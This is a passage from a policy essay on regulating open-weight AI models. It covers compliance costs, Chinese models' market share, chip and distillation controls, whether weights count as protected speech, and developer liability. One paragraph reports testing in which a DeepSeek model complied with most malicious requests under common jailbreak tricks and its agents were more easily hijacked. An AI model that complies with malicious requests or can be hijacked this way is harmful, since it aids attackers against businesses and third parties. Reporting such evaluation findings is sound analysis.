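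The letter's supporters also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for the same purpose. When the model is free, customers have more money left for the hardware. The motives on both sides are good reasons to check the arguments, but not evidence of which arguments are wrong.

How much a rule threatens competition depends on how it treats developers of different sizes. If a full set of safety tests costs $2m, it adds 2% to the cost of a model that took $100m to train but triples the cost of one that took $1m. A threshold like the $100m in the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt nearly all small developers. A mid-sized open developer just above the threshold would still have to pay for the tests, though it earns much less from each model than OpenAI does.

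The leading American developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that Congress grant it only to companies that promise to release capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have tested them. The released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so advanced that they gave away valuable secrets. The institute concedes that few models may meet all three conditions. If open models become more dangerous, there could be none that do, and the schedule would then put pressure on the evaluators to pass a model that they should fail.

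### Chinese models and the limits of national rules

Many of the people who want open models already use Chinese ones. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5%, according to Hugging Face figures cited by the Manhattan Institute. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese developers' models handled more than 45% of weekly tokens by April 2026. Uren reports that 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August went to open models, most of them Chinese.

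OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most users, so its figures may overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. But the figures also leave out everyone who runs a downloaded model on private computers, as the House report points out. Either way, if a limit applied only to American developers, users could easily find substitutes online.

The letter's signatories warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. Writers at Just Security argue that shutting down American open models would probably not slow China and would spread Chinese models faster. In the terms used for phosphate detergent, they expect the displaced share, *d*, to be close to one.

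Displacement could make some harms worse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models. Programs built on DeepSeek models that act on a user's behalf were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked. These differences would matter to businesses, though not to criminals who strip out the safeguards anyway. If rules pushed businesses from a fairly secure American open model to a less secure Chinese one, the result could resemble Sri Lanka's later pesticide restrictions, after which more toxic products seem to have replaced the banned ones.

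Supporters of limits have three replies. MacCarthy's is that the rule should cover every model on the American market, foreign or domestic, and make safety reviews a condition of access. Foreign models would then have no advantage among law-abiding businesses. Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that weights spread around the world in minutes and that "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy compares this to the claim that only outlaws would have guns if governments banned them. The comparison is generous to a ban on weights, since guns can't be copied for free, but a law can still reduce access without ending it.

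A second reply is that regulators could act further up the supply chain, as drug regulators did with the makers of ingredients. Chinese developers need chips, and some have learned from American models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training Kimi K3 on large numbers of Fable's answers. According to Stout, Kratsios also said Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Anthropic had earlier reported that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

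If the accusations are right, part of the foreign supply of open models depends on American suppliers, who can check their customers. In October Anthropic introduced new technical barriers to distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In November the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Amodei expects such measures to keep Chinese developers from overtaking American ones and thinks they would also hold back open models outside American jurisdiction.

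Stout considers chip controls little more than an expensive way to delay Chinese firms, because the controls have pushed those firms to develop their own chips. Research on a 2007 American export rule found that it reduced the targeted imports at first, but that the affected Chinese firms then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. A delay can still be useful if defenders use the time, as with the closure of the two methamphetamine suppliers in 1995.

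The third reply is cooperation with China, and both MacCarthy and Amodei think some is possible. Neither the Chinese nor the American government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, and the two countries already work together against online scams and child abuse networks. MacCarthy thinks the United States weakens its position by exempting open models from its own review, because it gives up something it could have offered China in return. Without China's cooperation, a strict ceiling on American open models would delay a dangerous capability by roughly the length of their lead over Chinese open models, and they currently have no lead.

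### Is publishing weights protected speech?

American courts are more wary of a licence to publish than of a licence to sell pesticides, because the First Amendment protects speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech. On one side, researchers publish and study them much as they do data or software, and a developer makes choices about how its model's output is expressed. On the other, nobody reads hundreds of billions of numbers to learn an idea, and most people who download weights only want to run them on a computer.

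The Third Circuit's ruling on gun files would favour the government if other courts adopted it, because it denies First Amendment protection to purely functional code with no expressive use. Model weights might still be protected, since a language model's whole output is text.

Even if weights are speech, the government may sometimes restrict them. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, from the free-expression group FIRE, explains the test that the Supreme Court set when it upheld a protester's conviction for burning a draft card in 1966. A restriction must fall within the government's powers, serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and limit no more expression than that interest requires. FIRE applies the test to AI systems that take actions, not to weights.

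A narrow limit on releasing weights would probably fare well under this test, and a broad one poorly. Preventing cyberattacks is an important interest unrelated to suppressing any opinion. A rule that blocked the release of models that had failed a specific hacking test would go little further than that interest requires, but a ban on all large open models would cover many that pose no such danger.

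Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, whatever the courts eventually decide. When a government requires permission to speak, American courts have long insisted on clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. The current federal framework is unpublished, so it could hardly meet the requirement for clear criteria if it became compulsory. The American AI Security Act does better on speed, because a developer could release its model if the NSA missed its deadline.

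Restrictions on foreign models face another obstacle because the emergency-powers law that presidents use for sanctions exempts informational materials. Stout notes that courts relied on this exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects courts to uphold rules on services and transactions, such as a cloud firm selling access to a model, more readily than a ban on the model file itself.

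### Who should pay when a model causes harm

Courts can also influence releases by awarding damages for harm afterwards. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. The examples it describes involve ChatGPT and Gemini, whose owners run the models themselves and can see the conversations.

FIRE fears that broad liability would make developers withhold useful information. It cites two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide and lost their case against the publisher because the court did not want the threat of lawsuits to silence authors. But an AI model, unlike a book, also acts on a user's behalf, and FIRE accepts that the First Amendment may not protect every function equally.

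The argument for letting people sue the developer of an open model is that only the developer could have tested the model before anyone had it. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. MacCarthy thinks developers should have to reduce the foreseeable risks of ordinary use whether or not they publish the weights. The objection is that a developer cannot see or stop what people do with its open model, and that somebody else may have altered the model before it caused harm. A developer liable for all such harm would probably not release anything, and its users might switch to a Chinese developer that American courts cannot easily reach.

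A narrower rule would hold developers responsible only for dangers that reasonable testing would have found. This would give them a reason to test properly without making them liable for harms that nobody could have foreseen. But a court would have to decide what counted as reasonable testing in a field where tests go out of date within a year.

Hosts that only store files are probably safer from lawsuits, because the law that shielded eBay from the government's case over defeat devices could also protect a site that stores other people's weights. Policymakers in Washington have discussed changing this for some models, and Lawfare mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese ones. A cloud firm that runs a model and charges for its answers has less protection, since it produces the output itself. According to Stout, firms that provide access may be able to prevent misuse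 most cheaply, because they can observe how customers use a model.

Existing law already makes the worst users liable. Someone who uses an open model to break into a hospital's computers commits a crime, but police may never find the attacker, and few attackers could pay for the damage. Liability works much better on businesses. DoorDash told the House investigators that it treats all its models' output as untrusted and checks that model files have not changed, and a company that expects to be sued for its chatbot's mistakes has a good reason to do the same.
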